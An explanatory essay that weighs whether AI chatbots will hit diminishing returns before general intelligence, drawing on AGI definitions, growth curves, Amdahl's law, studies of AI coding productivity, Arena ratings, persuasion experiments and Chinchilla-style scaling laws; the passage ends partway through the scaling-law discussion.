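# Will AI chatbots hit diminishing returns before general intelligence?

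## What does it mean to say that chatbots will plateau short of general intelligence?

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Chatbots have improved quickly since 2022. Some people expect them to keep improving until they match humans across most or all cognitive tasks, a level usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Others expect each gain to take more resources than the last, until progress levels off well short of AGI. People have regularly predicted such a "wall" since 2022.

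The sceptical view combines three claims: that returns diminish, that progress has a ceiling, and that the ceiling lies below AGI. Someone can accept one and reject the next. Telling them apart requires a rough idea of how a chatbot works and what "AGI" is supposed to mean.

### How developers build a chatbot

A neural network is, in effect, a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network, most of it written by people. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount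 of reasoning, since all of these help with prediction. At this stage it is good at continuing a document but rather poor at answering a question.

Reinforcement learning instead uses scores for the model's own attempts at a task, given by a person, another model or an automatic checker. Training makes the steps behind high-scoring attempts more likely, so nobody has to write out the right answer in advance. Developers use reinforcement learning to make models more helpful and to produce reasoning models, which are LLMs that work through a problem at length before they answer.

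After training, the parameters normally stay fixed. Inference compute is the computing power used to run the trained model. With more of it, the same model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or try a problem several ways and keep the best attempt. The developer pays a large sum for training before release, and each question then adds a small inference cost.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, says that later training stages, often built on synthetic reinforcement-learning tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as pre-training, or more. So even solid evidence that pre-training yields smaller gains than it used to would not settle whether chatbots as a whole will plateau.

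A chatbot product combines a model with web search, memory, tools, an interface and a price. A company can improve the product without changing the model, for instance by connecting a search engine so that the model no longer has to rely on what it learned in training. Conversely, a company can put a much stronger model behind the same chat window, and a person who mostly wants help with emails may hardly notice. The relevant system for the question of general intelligence is the most capable one that anyone can build from a model and its tools, which may be far ahead of what the average user sees.

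### Which general intelligence?

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it in the 2000s. It has never had an agreed meaning. "Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, compared nine definitions and proposed a series of levels rather than a single threshold.

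The second rung of that ladder, "Competent AGI", is a fairly modest definition. A system at this level performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The comparison group is people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. Morris and colleagues regard this rung as the best catch-all for existing definitions, and Genewein and colleagues use it as their definition of AGI.

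*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and only 100% qualifies as AGI, so a high score on one ability can't make up for a low score on another. The paper gave GPT-4 (2023) 27% and GPT-5 (2025) 57%. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

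The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets an even more demanding standard. Since 2018 it has defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues place that threshold two levels above Competent AGI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) goes further, defining "full" AGI as a system that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously, at or beyond expert level.

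Suppose progress stops in 2032, when the best chatbots match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks and can learn new ones, but good lawyers, engineers and managers still outperform them. These chatbots would have reached general intelligence by the standard of Competent AGI, but plateaued short of it by OpenAI's charter, because they would not outperform humans at most valuable work. Or suppose a system is flawless at nine of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities but cannot store new memories. Its score could not pass 90%, so it would not be AGI on their definition, however many jobs it took over. They say their score measures human-level cognition and does not directly predict automation.

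*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checks the claim against five families of definition. The claim passed on definitions based purely on task performance. It failed on the "Levels" ladder, on the psychometric approach of Hendrycks and colleagues, and on definitions that measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The result for economic definitions was undecided because evidence that AI was replacing labour was lacking. The definitions do disagree, but one author chose and scored them all, so the results illustrate that disagreement more than they measure it.

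*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) disputes the human yardstick itself. It contends that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and favours measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. That objection has some force, but a forecast that chatbots will plateau "short of AGI" still tells a reader very little unless the forecaster says which definition of AGI they mean.

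### The plateau argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The early gains came cheaply.
2. Each further gain costs more than the one before.
3. There is a ceiling that systems of this kind cannot pass, however much anyone spends.
4. That ceiling lies below AGI.

No statement in this list implies the next. The table below illustrates this with four simple patterns of growth. "Effort" could be money, computing power or research time, and the ability scores are invented.

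| Shape of growth | Effort 1 | Effort 2 | Effort 4 | Effort 8 | Effort 16 | Effort 32 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: doubles with each unit | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion | none |
| Linear: adds 5 with each unit | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | none |
| Logarithmic: adds 25 with each doubling of effort | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 | none |
| Logistic: almost doubles at first, then levels off | 2 | 4 | 14 | 72 | 99.8 | just under 100 | 100 |

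Early gains that take little effort are consistent with every row of the table. After four units of effort, the exponential curve is at 16 and the logistic curve is at 14, so they would be hard to tell apart with slightly noisy data. Attempts to fit logistic curves to real AI measurements have the same problem. Concluding that later gains will take more effort requires a separate reason, such as the idea that researchers find the easy improvements first. Genewein and colleagues list this among the possible obstacles to progress, but they also list an opposing effect, that more capable AI may make research more efficient.

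Progress can require increasing effort without having a ceiling, as the logarithmic row shows. Going from 1 unit of effort to 2 adds 25 points, while going from 16 to 17 adds about 2. These are diminishing returns in the strict sense, where each equal addition of effort produces a smaller improvement than the one before. Yet the curve never stops rising, and by 32 units it has passed the level at which the logistic curve levels off. Only the logistic row shows bounded progress, which approaches a limit that no amount of effort can exceed.

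A plateau is a lasting period in which capabilities rise little or not at all, and it can happen with or without a ceiling. On the logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling, a score of 1,000 would take about a trillion units of effort. Nobody could afford that much, and progress would stall once effort stopped growing. Capabilities can also be far from a plateau even though a ceiling exists. At 4 units of effort, for example, the logistic curve is still getting steeper.

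The pace of progress therefore depends on how fast effort grows. If effort doubles every year, each column of the table is one year after the last, and the logarithmic curve gains a steady 25 points a year despite diminishing returns per dollar. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply a 1.5-fold yearly improvement in hardware per dollar by a 2.5-fold rise in investment and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, but warn that each factor is uncertain. If investment went flat and the other two factors held up (a generous assumption, since both depend on money), effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year, and a logarithmic curve would keep climbing at a little over 60% of its former pace. Real capabilities may not follow a logarithm, however. Genewein and colleagues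 think that growth in capabilities could turn out linear, exponential or anything in between.

The last distinction, between having a ceiling and having a ceiling below AGI, gets the least attention and probably matters most. If AGI is at 60 on the table's scale, the logistic curve passes it before 8 units of effort, even though that curve has a ceiling. If AGI is at 120, the logistic curve never reaches it, but the logarithmic curve does at about 28 units, despite its diminishing returns.

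Nobody knows where AGI sits on any such scale, and the usual tests are a poor guide because most have a maximum score. A system's score may level off only because the test has no harder questions left, which is known as benchmark saturation. An alternative measure, the time horizon, has no upper limit. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

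Few dispute that AI has some ceiling. Genewein and colleagues accept that physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligence, but they consider it unlikely that AI would level off at or near the human level, especially if one counts large groups of AI systems working together. They reason that people can copy software exactly, run it faster and give it more memory as hardware improves, and can do none of this with a brain. This argument is about artificial intelligence in general, whereas the plateau argument concerns one method of building it. Genewein and colleagues are much less optimistic about that method. In the same report, they describe a relatively broad consensus that pre-training, fine-tuning, longer reasoning and tools, as they stand, are insufficient for human-level AGI. Missing pieces include continual learning and robust decision-making in interactive settings. The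 "consensus" is their own reading of their field, and they work for a company that is trying to build AGI, though that would if anything tempt them to overrate the method.

So the two camps may disagree less than it seems. Sceptics can be right that today's design will plateau below AGI while optimists are right that its successors will not. Genewein and colleagues treat continual learning and the other missing pieces as evolutions of the current paradigm that many people are already working on. The plateau argument is a useful guide to the future only if those successors also plateau below AGI or take a long time to arrive.

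### "AI-Fizzle" and its relatives

*Five Worlds of AI*, a 2023 blog post by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, sketches five extreme scenarios. The first, "AI-Fizzle", is a disappointing future in which AI progress stalls fairly soon. AI still matters in this world, so they compare it not to a cryptocurrency-style flop but to nuclear power, whose promise seemed limitless at first but was still mostly unrealised decades later.

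They offer two ways this could happen. One is political, since many people blame the disappointment of nuclear power on society rather than the technology. The other is economic. The data and computation needed might rise so steeply with performance and reliability that a human remains cheaper and more dependable for most jobs. The economic route doesn't require a ceiling on performance, and it corresponds to the logarithmic row of the table once the cost of each improvement is included.

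AI-Fizzle overlaps with a plateau short of AGI but is not the same thing, because Aaronson and Barak define AI-Fizzle by AI's effect on society. Chatbots could stop short of AGI and still change society as much as the industrial revolution did. That would be closer to the scenario they call "Futurama", in which AI does many experts' tasks at a fraction of the cost but remains a tool. AI could also fizzle after AGI arrived, if the system cost too much to run. Aaronson and Barak do not assign probabilities to any of their five scenarios.

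Policy bodies have since written their own plateau scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* includes "Plateau", in which AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) has separate "Progress Stalls" and "Progress Slows" scenarios, as well as two in which progress continues or accelerates.

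## Why do chatbot products improve fast at first, and why do later gains feel smaller?

These scenarios appeal to people partly because of everyday experience. Within two years of its release in late 2022, ChatGPT gained web search, file uploads, spoken conversation and memory. Later updates have tended to feel smaller, and many users were unimpressed even by GPT-5, a new generation of model, in August 2025. Updates could feel smaller even if the models were improving as fast as before, because companies make the easy product improvements first and users gradually lose the ability to notice improvements in the underlying model.

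### The easy improvements run out

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as little more than a text box connected to a language model. It could not look anything up, open a file or recall a previous conversation. The company then added these abilities one at a time.

| Date | What OpenAI added to ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Plugins, which connect the chatbot to outside services, including an early web browser |
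| July 2023 | Code Interpreter for paying subscribers, which runs programs and works on uploaded files |
| September 2023 | Spoken conversation, and questions about images |
| February 2024 | Memory across conversations, at first for a small group of users |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, a faster model, for free users, along with web browsing and file uploads |
| October 2024 | A built-in search engine with links to its sources |

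Several of these additions required fairly little of the model, but each gave the product an ability it had lacked. A product can gain a particular ability only once. Search, for example, has improved since 2024, but no later version will repeat the jump from having no search to having some.

Later gains also feel smaller because sensible teams build the most valuable features first. Suppose a team has ten possible features, each of which takes a month to build. If it builds them in order of value, users will see smaller gains every month, even though the team works just as well in month ten as in month one. In practice, later features are also harder to build, because each one has to work alongside all the existing ones.

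Falling prices follow a similar pattern. Obegi (2026), who runs an AI hedge fund and argues that AI is reaching a plateau, says the price of GPT-4-class output has fallen about 200-fold, from $30 to $0.15 per million tokens. Ordinary users notice when a price cut makes a paid feature free. After that, they don't notice further cuts, though these still matter a great deal to businesses that pay by the token.

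However, a better model can make new features worth building. In February 2025 OpenAI added "deep research", which spends several minutes searching and reading before it writes a report, and in July 2025 it added an agent that can operate a web browser. Neither would have been much use with the 2022 model, which lost track of a task after a few steps. A year with few product improvements could therefore mean that the models have stalled, or only that the company has finished one batch of features and the next is not ready.

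### Amdahl's law

AI now writes a large share of the code at many software companies, including the companies that make chatbots. It might seem that they should be able to build new features many times faster than before. A formula from computer engineering explains why they usually can't. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the underlying argument in 1967 about machines with several processors, and it applies to any job in which only some of the steps get faster:

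S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the steps that speed up, *s* is how many times faster those steps become, and *S* is the speed-up of the whole job.

Suppose a feature takes ten weeks, with three spent writing code and seven spent deciding what to build and reviewing, testing and releasing the code. Coding's share of the work, *p*, is then 0.3. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, those three weeks shrink to about a day and a half, and the whole job takes 7.3 weeks.

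| Coding becomes | Total time | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| no faster | 10 weeks | 1.00 |
| 2 times faster | 8.5 weeks | 1.18 |
| 10 times faster | 7.3 weeks | 1.37 |
| 100 times faster | 7.03 weeks | 1.42 |
| instant | 7 weeks | 1.43 |

The first tenfold improvement in coding saves 2.7 weeks, but the next saves less than two days, even though it may be just as impressive technically. No coding tool, however good, can raise the overall speed-up above a factor of 1.43.

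This ceiling is real, but the seven weeks of other work set it, so it rises when AI takes over some of that work. If AI could also handle most of the testing and reviewing, *p* would rise to 0.6 and the ceiling to 2.5. Speeding up every step AI handles tenfold would then make the whole job 2.17 times faster. The same arithmetic applies to AI laboratories' own research, where AI does a growing share of the work.

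### More code, but not many more products

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for this pattern in data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The data cover three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task alone. The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the week of adoption might have been using AI privately. To check that their method did not produce spurious effects, they also ran the analysis on coding tools without AI.

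Developers' commits, the sets of changes they save as they work, rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% with autocomplete and the first kind of agent, and by 180% with all three generations of tools. The effect shrank at each later stage of production. With all three generations, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

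The number of lines is a poor measure of output because AI-written code can be wordy. The drop from a 180% rise in commits to a 30% rise in releases is more informative. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to human bottlenecks. To gauge how much human work limits the output of AI, they estimate the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. A value of zero means that the two must be used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher values mean that more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low.

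To get a feel for that number, suppose that a stage of production gives equal weight to the code that AI supplies, *A*, and the human effort that goes into checking and combining it, *H*. (The equal weights are an assumption for the sake of the example.) With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With *A* and *H* both at 1, output is 1. If AI doubles the code while human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Ten times as much code raises output by 26%, and unlimited code raises it almost no further. This limit is tighter than the one in Amdahl's law, under which making half of a job twice as fast speeds up the whole job by 33%, and making that half ten times as fast speeds it up by 82%.

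Demirer and colleagues also tracked new apps on four software marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Releases have risen since mid-2025, sharply on the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased on any of the four. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, notes in its summary that neither downloads nor user reviews kept pace with the extra releases. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies build for internal use.

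*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the bottleneck at one mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced a goal that AI should double the number of pull requests each engineer completed, within twelve months. A pull request is a package of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to approve. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used AI tools and when.

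The firm hit its target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Other things at the firm also changed during that time, so He and colleagues compared the change in developers' output after they adopted AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither figure is clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods attribute too much of the rise in early 2026 to general changes over time. That is plausible but hard to prove, because developers chose how much to use AI.

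Engineers do not appear to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Output also did not jump when the officer announced the goal. It rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI, and kept rising as that developer used it more.

Review was harder to scale up. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The company responded to this bottleneck by expanding automated review from 19% to 84% of pull requests, which increased *p* in Amdahl's law, the share of the work that is sped up.

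It is hard to say whether this worked. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals would not show slow damage to the code, and He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how easy the code will be to maintain.

They also found that adoption raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation. Still, the results roughly fit the idea that products get harder to improve as they age. A young chatbot company works mostly on new code, but five years later it has a large system that hundreds of millions of people depend on.

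### Better answers can look the same

Users mostly ask chatbots easy questions, which leave little room for improvement. If one model gets 98% of these questions right and its successor gets 99.5%, someone who asks 20 questions a week will get a wrong answer from the old model about once every two and a half weeks and from the new one about once every ten weeks. Few people track errors closely enough to notice that difference.

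If both models attempt a task of 100 steps, each as easy as one of those questions, and a single error ruins the result, the old model finishes correctly 13% of the time and the new one 61%. Real agents can sometimes catch and correct their own mistakes, so the numbers would differ in practice, but an improvement that users barely notice in conversation can still determine whether a model is useful for long tasks.

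The best-known ranking of chatbots relies on the judgement of ordinary users. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where a visitor types a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, familiar from chess. If one model leads another by *d* points, its expected share of the votes, ties aside, is

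1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chatbot with a 400-point lead wins ten comparisons for every one it loses. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons, a 44-point lead 56%, and a 13-point lead 52%.

By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had gathered 9.2 million votes on 427 models in its main text ranking. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points. The second model had 1,520 and the tenth had 1,501, so visitors comparing the first and tenth models would be expected to choose the tenth 46% of the time. In the category for software and IT questions, the top two models were one point apart. Small leads are especially suspect because some companies have been able to test several private variants of a model on the site and publish only the best score.

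Obegi bases much of his case for a plateau on these ratings. He calculates that the top rating was rising by about 44 points a quarter in early 2025, but by about 13 a quarter in February 2026. Each quarter's best model would beat the previous quarter's in 56% of comparisons at the earlier pace and in 52% at the later one. He expected the gains to keep shrinking, and so far they have. The leading model had about 1,505 points in February, which implies that the top rating has risen by about 7 points a quarter since then. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was still in seventh place in November.

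The slowdown on Arena is real, but it is less clear what has slowed. Suppose a new model gives a visibly better answer to one question in ten, and on the other nine visitors can't tell the difference and vote at random. The new model will win 10% of the votes outright plus half of the remaining 90%, for a total of 55%, which is a rating lead of 35 points. Even perfect answers to that tenth of the questions would not widen the lead unless visitors started asking harder ones, so the rating would level off even if the model kept improving.

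Obegi also uses an invalid comparison to conclude that the models themselves have barely become more intelligent. He sets a 160-fold increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete against an 18% increase in Elo, from about 1,274 to 1,505. The zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary, so a percentage increase in Elo is meaningless. The 231-point gap means that the later model would win about 79% of comparisons with the earlier one, which is a substantial improvement even on everyday questions.

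He attributes the longer tasks to the system around the model, in which several copies can use tools, share memory and check one another's work. Even if he is right, the question of general intelligence concerns the whole system, not just the model.

### Is the ceiling in the model or in the task?

Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, report what looks more like a hard ceiling. Forty-seven volunteers put the same 62 open-ended questions to ten chatbots between December 2025 and February 2026, then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how faithfully it matched an expert-written reference answer. The researchers converted the ratings into a "deviation", where 0% is a perfect match and 100% is the worst possible score.

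Eight of the ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama, scored between 77.6% and 80.5%. Such close scores among products from rival companies suggest that they have all run into the same obstacle. These chatbots also tended to do badly on the same questions. Aledhari and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the companies train their models in similar ways, the test has reached the limit of what it can measure, or returns really are diminishing.

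The third reason is hard to believe because the other two chatbots, Claude and Gemini, scored 47.0% and 49.4%, far ahead of the rest. A general limit on language models at the time therefore can't explain the eight lower scores. One of the eight was also partly a duplicate, because Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT were running the same model.

There are also reasons to doubt the measurement. A score of 80% corresponds to an average rating of 1.8 out of 5, close to "mostly unfaithful", and the eight chatbots scored nearly that badly in mathematics and coding. It seems more likely that they gave acceptable answers that didn't resemble the reference. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer with a different structure or emphasis could score poorly. Because they tested every model in the same few months, their results can't show whether progress was slowing.

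Research on persuasion offers a better example of a limit set by the task. For *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write short messages arguing for positions on American policy. In April and May 2024 they surveyed 25,982 adults in the United States, some of whom read one of these messages before giving their opinion. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points.

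Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as size increased. In the researchers' main analysis, making a model ten times larger added about 2.9 points, so each further gain of 2.9 points required another tenfold increase. A curve that flattens more sharply fitted the data somewhat better. On that curve, a model ten times the size of the largest in the study would gain less than one point over it, and a model a hundred times the size would gain 1.25. The sizes of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus are secret, so the researchers had to assume a figure, but other assumptions led to much the same result.

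Hackenburg and colleagues also found a likely reason for the flattening. The best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was whether its messages were coherent, on topic and on the correct side of the argument. The leading models already had the top score on this measure, and messages of 150 to 250 words limit what any writer can do. None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers who wrote messages for comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that larger models might soon reach an effective ceiling, but they limited this conclusion to single messages.

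Two years later, a team with the same lead author gave the models a different task, persuading people in live text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to compare AI with human persuaders, who included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more.

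The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. The coaching helped at most a little, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised donations by more than three times as much as talking to professional fundraisers did.

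The 2025 ceiling evidently reflected, in large part, the limits of what a short message can do. The two studies used different countries, issues and models, so their percentages are not directly comparable, and the later result does not establish that more intelligent models are more persuasive. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Most of its advantage seems to have come from making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 for the restricted version.

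Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to almost zero.

Participants were almost entirely unable to tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had made things up, and false claims left them feeling just as well informed as true ones. If this holds for ordinary chatbot use, users might barely notice if a company halved its model's factual errors.

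### Harder tasks and growing bills

If easy questions hide the differences between models, the same two models should score further apart on a harder task. Arena has a separate ranking for web development, in which each model builds a working web page and visitors judge the result. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on Arena's rankings for mid-October, and IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from late November, together allow two such comparisons. Both involve Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

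| Pair of models | Task | Ratings | Expected win rate of the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 (October) | Coding questions in chat | 1,542 and 1,540 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 (October) | Building a web page | 1,786 and 1,654 | 68% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3 (November) | Everyday chat | 1,527 and 1,488 | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3 (November) | Building a web page | 1,769 and 1,658 | 65% |

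People who asked GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 a coding question could not tell which was better, but people who had them build something preferred GPT-6 Astra about two times in three. IT之家 warns readers not to compare scores from different rankings. Using win rates only partly avoids that problem, because the voters and their requests also differ, and two pairs of models is a small sample. Still, the larger gap on building tasks is what one would expect if everyday questions were too easy to separate good models from better ones.

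Everyday chat ratings can fall even as a company improves its models for difficult work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in late May 2026, emphasizing coding agents and multi-step reasoning. It has 1,482 points on the everyday chat ranking, 21 fewer than the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Growth in users and revenue is weaker evidence that the models are improving. In 2025, as Obegi's quarterly gains shrank, ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from 400 million in February to 800 million in October, by OpenAI's count. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $10 billion that June, nearly twice the figure for 2024. Many people found the product worth using and paying for, but a service can also grow because it is cheap, well advertised or already on people's phones, and it can keep spreading for years after it stops improving.

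Spending by experienced users is more informative, and the company that He and colleagues studied recorded it. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its average monthly bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Part of that increase came from developers switching from another tool, Cursor, whose cost isn't in the records. Over the same months, output per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7, or roughly 18 additional pull requests a month. If AI was responsible for all of them, each one cost about $45 in Claude Code fees, compared with less than $2 per pull request in July 2025. The return on each dollar had fallen steeply, but $45 is still less than most companies pay for an hour of an engineer's time.

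## How much does each extra unit of computing power buy?

Developers also get falling returns when they train models, and have measured them carefully. Since 2020 they have used scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the computing power ("compute") used to train it. Under the best-known formula, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the error that further training could remove. It is harder to say how much this improves a model's abilities, and the argument about a plateau largely depends on the answer.

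### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The loss measures prediction error. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.30, one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of zero.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell along smooth curves. When the model's size suits the budget and data are plentiful, their law for compute is

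L = (C₀/C)^0.05

where *C* is the training compute and *C₀* is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. Halving it takes 2²⁰ times the compute, which is about a million. The formula has no floor, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten at some point before the loss reaches zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

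L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the floor, the loss that a perfect predictor would still have.
- *A/N^α* is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- *B/D^β* is the extra loss that comes from its limited training data.
- *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants that the researchers fit to the results. The larger an exponent, the faster its term shrinks.

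The last two terms of the formula add up to the reducible error, the part that a bigger model and more text can remove.

Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more text. For a budget ten times as large, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as big and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. They trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters and normally falls over a run. Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule for all its models, whatever the amount of data, so it measured the loss for smaller amounts of data partway through a run, before the rate had finished falling. Hoffmann and colleagues say this made training on less data look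 less effective than it was.

To test the new recipe, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in many subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. The gain required no additional compute, so how much a unit of compute improves a model depends partly on how well developers know how to use it.

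### Ten times the compute

If a developer splits each budget in the best way, the two reducible terms shrink at the same rate, and the law simplifies to

reducible error ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

Hoffmann and colleagues published exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, which give a *γ* of 0.154. Ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.154), or 70%, of the reducible error. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 91, times the compute.

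Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, checked this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of the dots on a published chart. Their exponents were 0.348 and 0.366, which raises *γ* to 0.178. On these figures, ten times the compute removes 34% of the reducible error, and halving that error takes about 49 times the compute instead of 91.

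| Training compute | Reducible error left, Hoffmann and colleagues | Reducible error left, Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 70% | 66% |
| 100 | 49% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 24% | 19% |

Both columns show diminishing returns in the strict sense. With the original exponents, the first 9 extra units of compute remove 30 percentage points of error and the next 90 remove 21, so a unit in the second batch removes about a fourteenth as much error as one in the first.

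The replication also found that the program used to fit the original curve had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team later confirmed. Rounding the exponents for publication made the fit even worse. The corrected curve agrees with the ratio Hoffmann's team used to train Chinchilla, about 20 tokens of text per parameter, while the published exponents would have called for about 70.

The two fits also differ in how much error is left to remove. With the unrounded original constants, a model of Chinchilla's size and data has a loss of 1.92, of which 1.69 is the floor and 0.23 is reducible. With the corrected constants, the loss is 1.97, the floor is 1.82, and 0.16 is reducible. Tenfold compute would lower the total loss by about 3% in either case. A small change in the curve fitted to the same experiments nearly halves the compute needed for an improvement and cuts the reducible loss by about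 30%.

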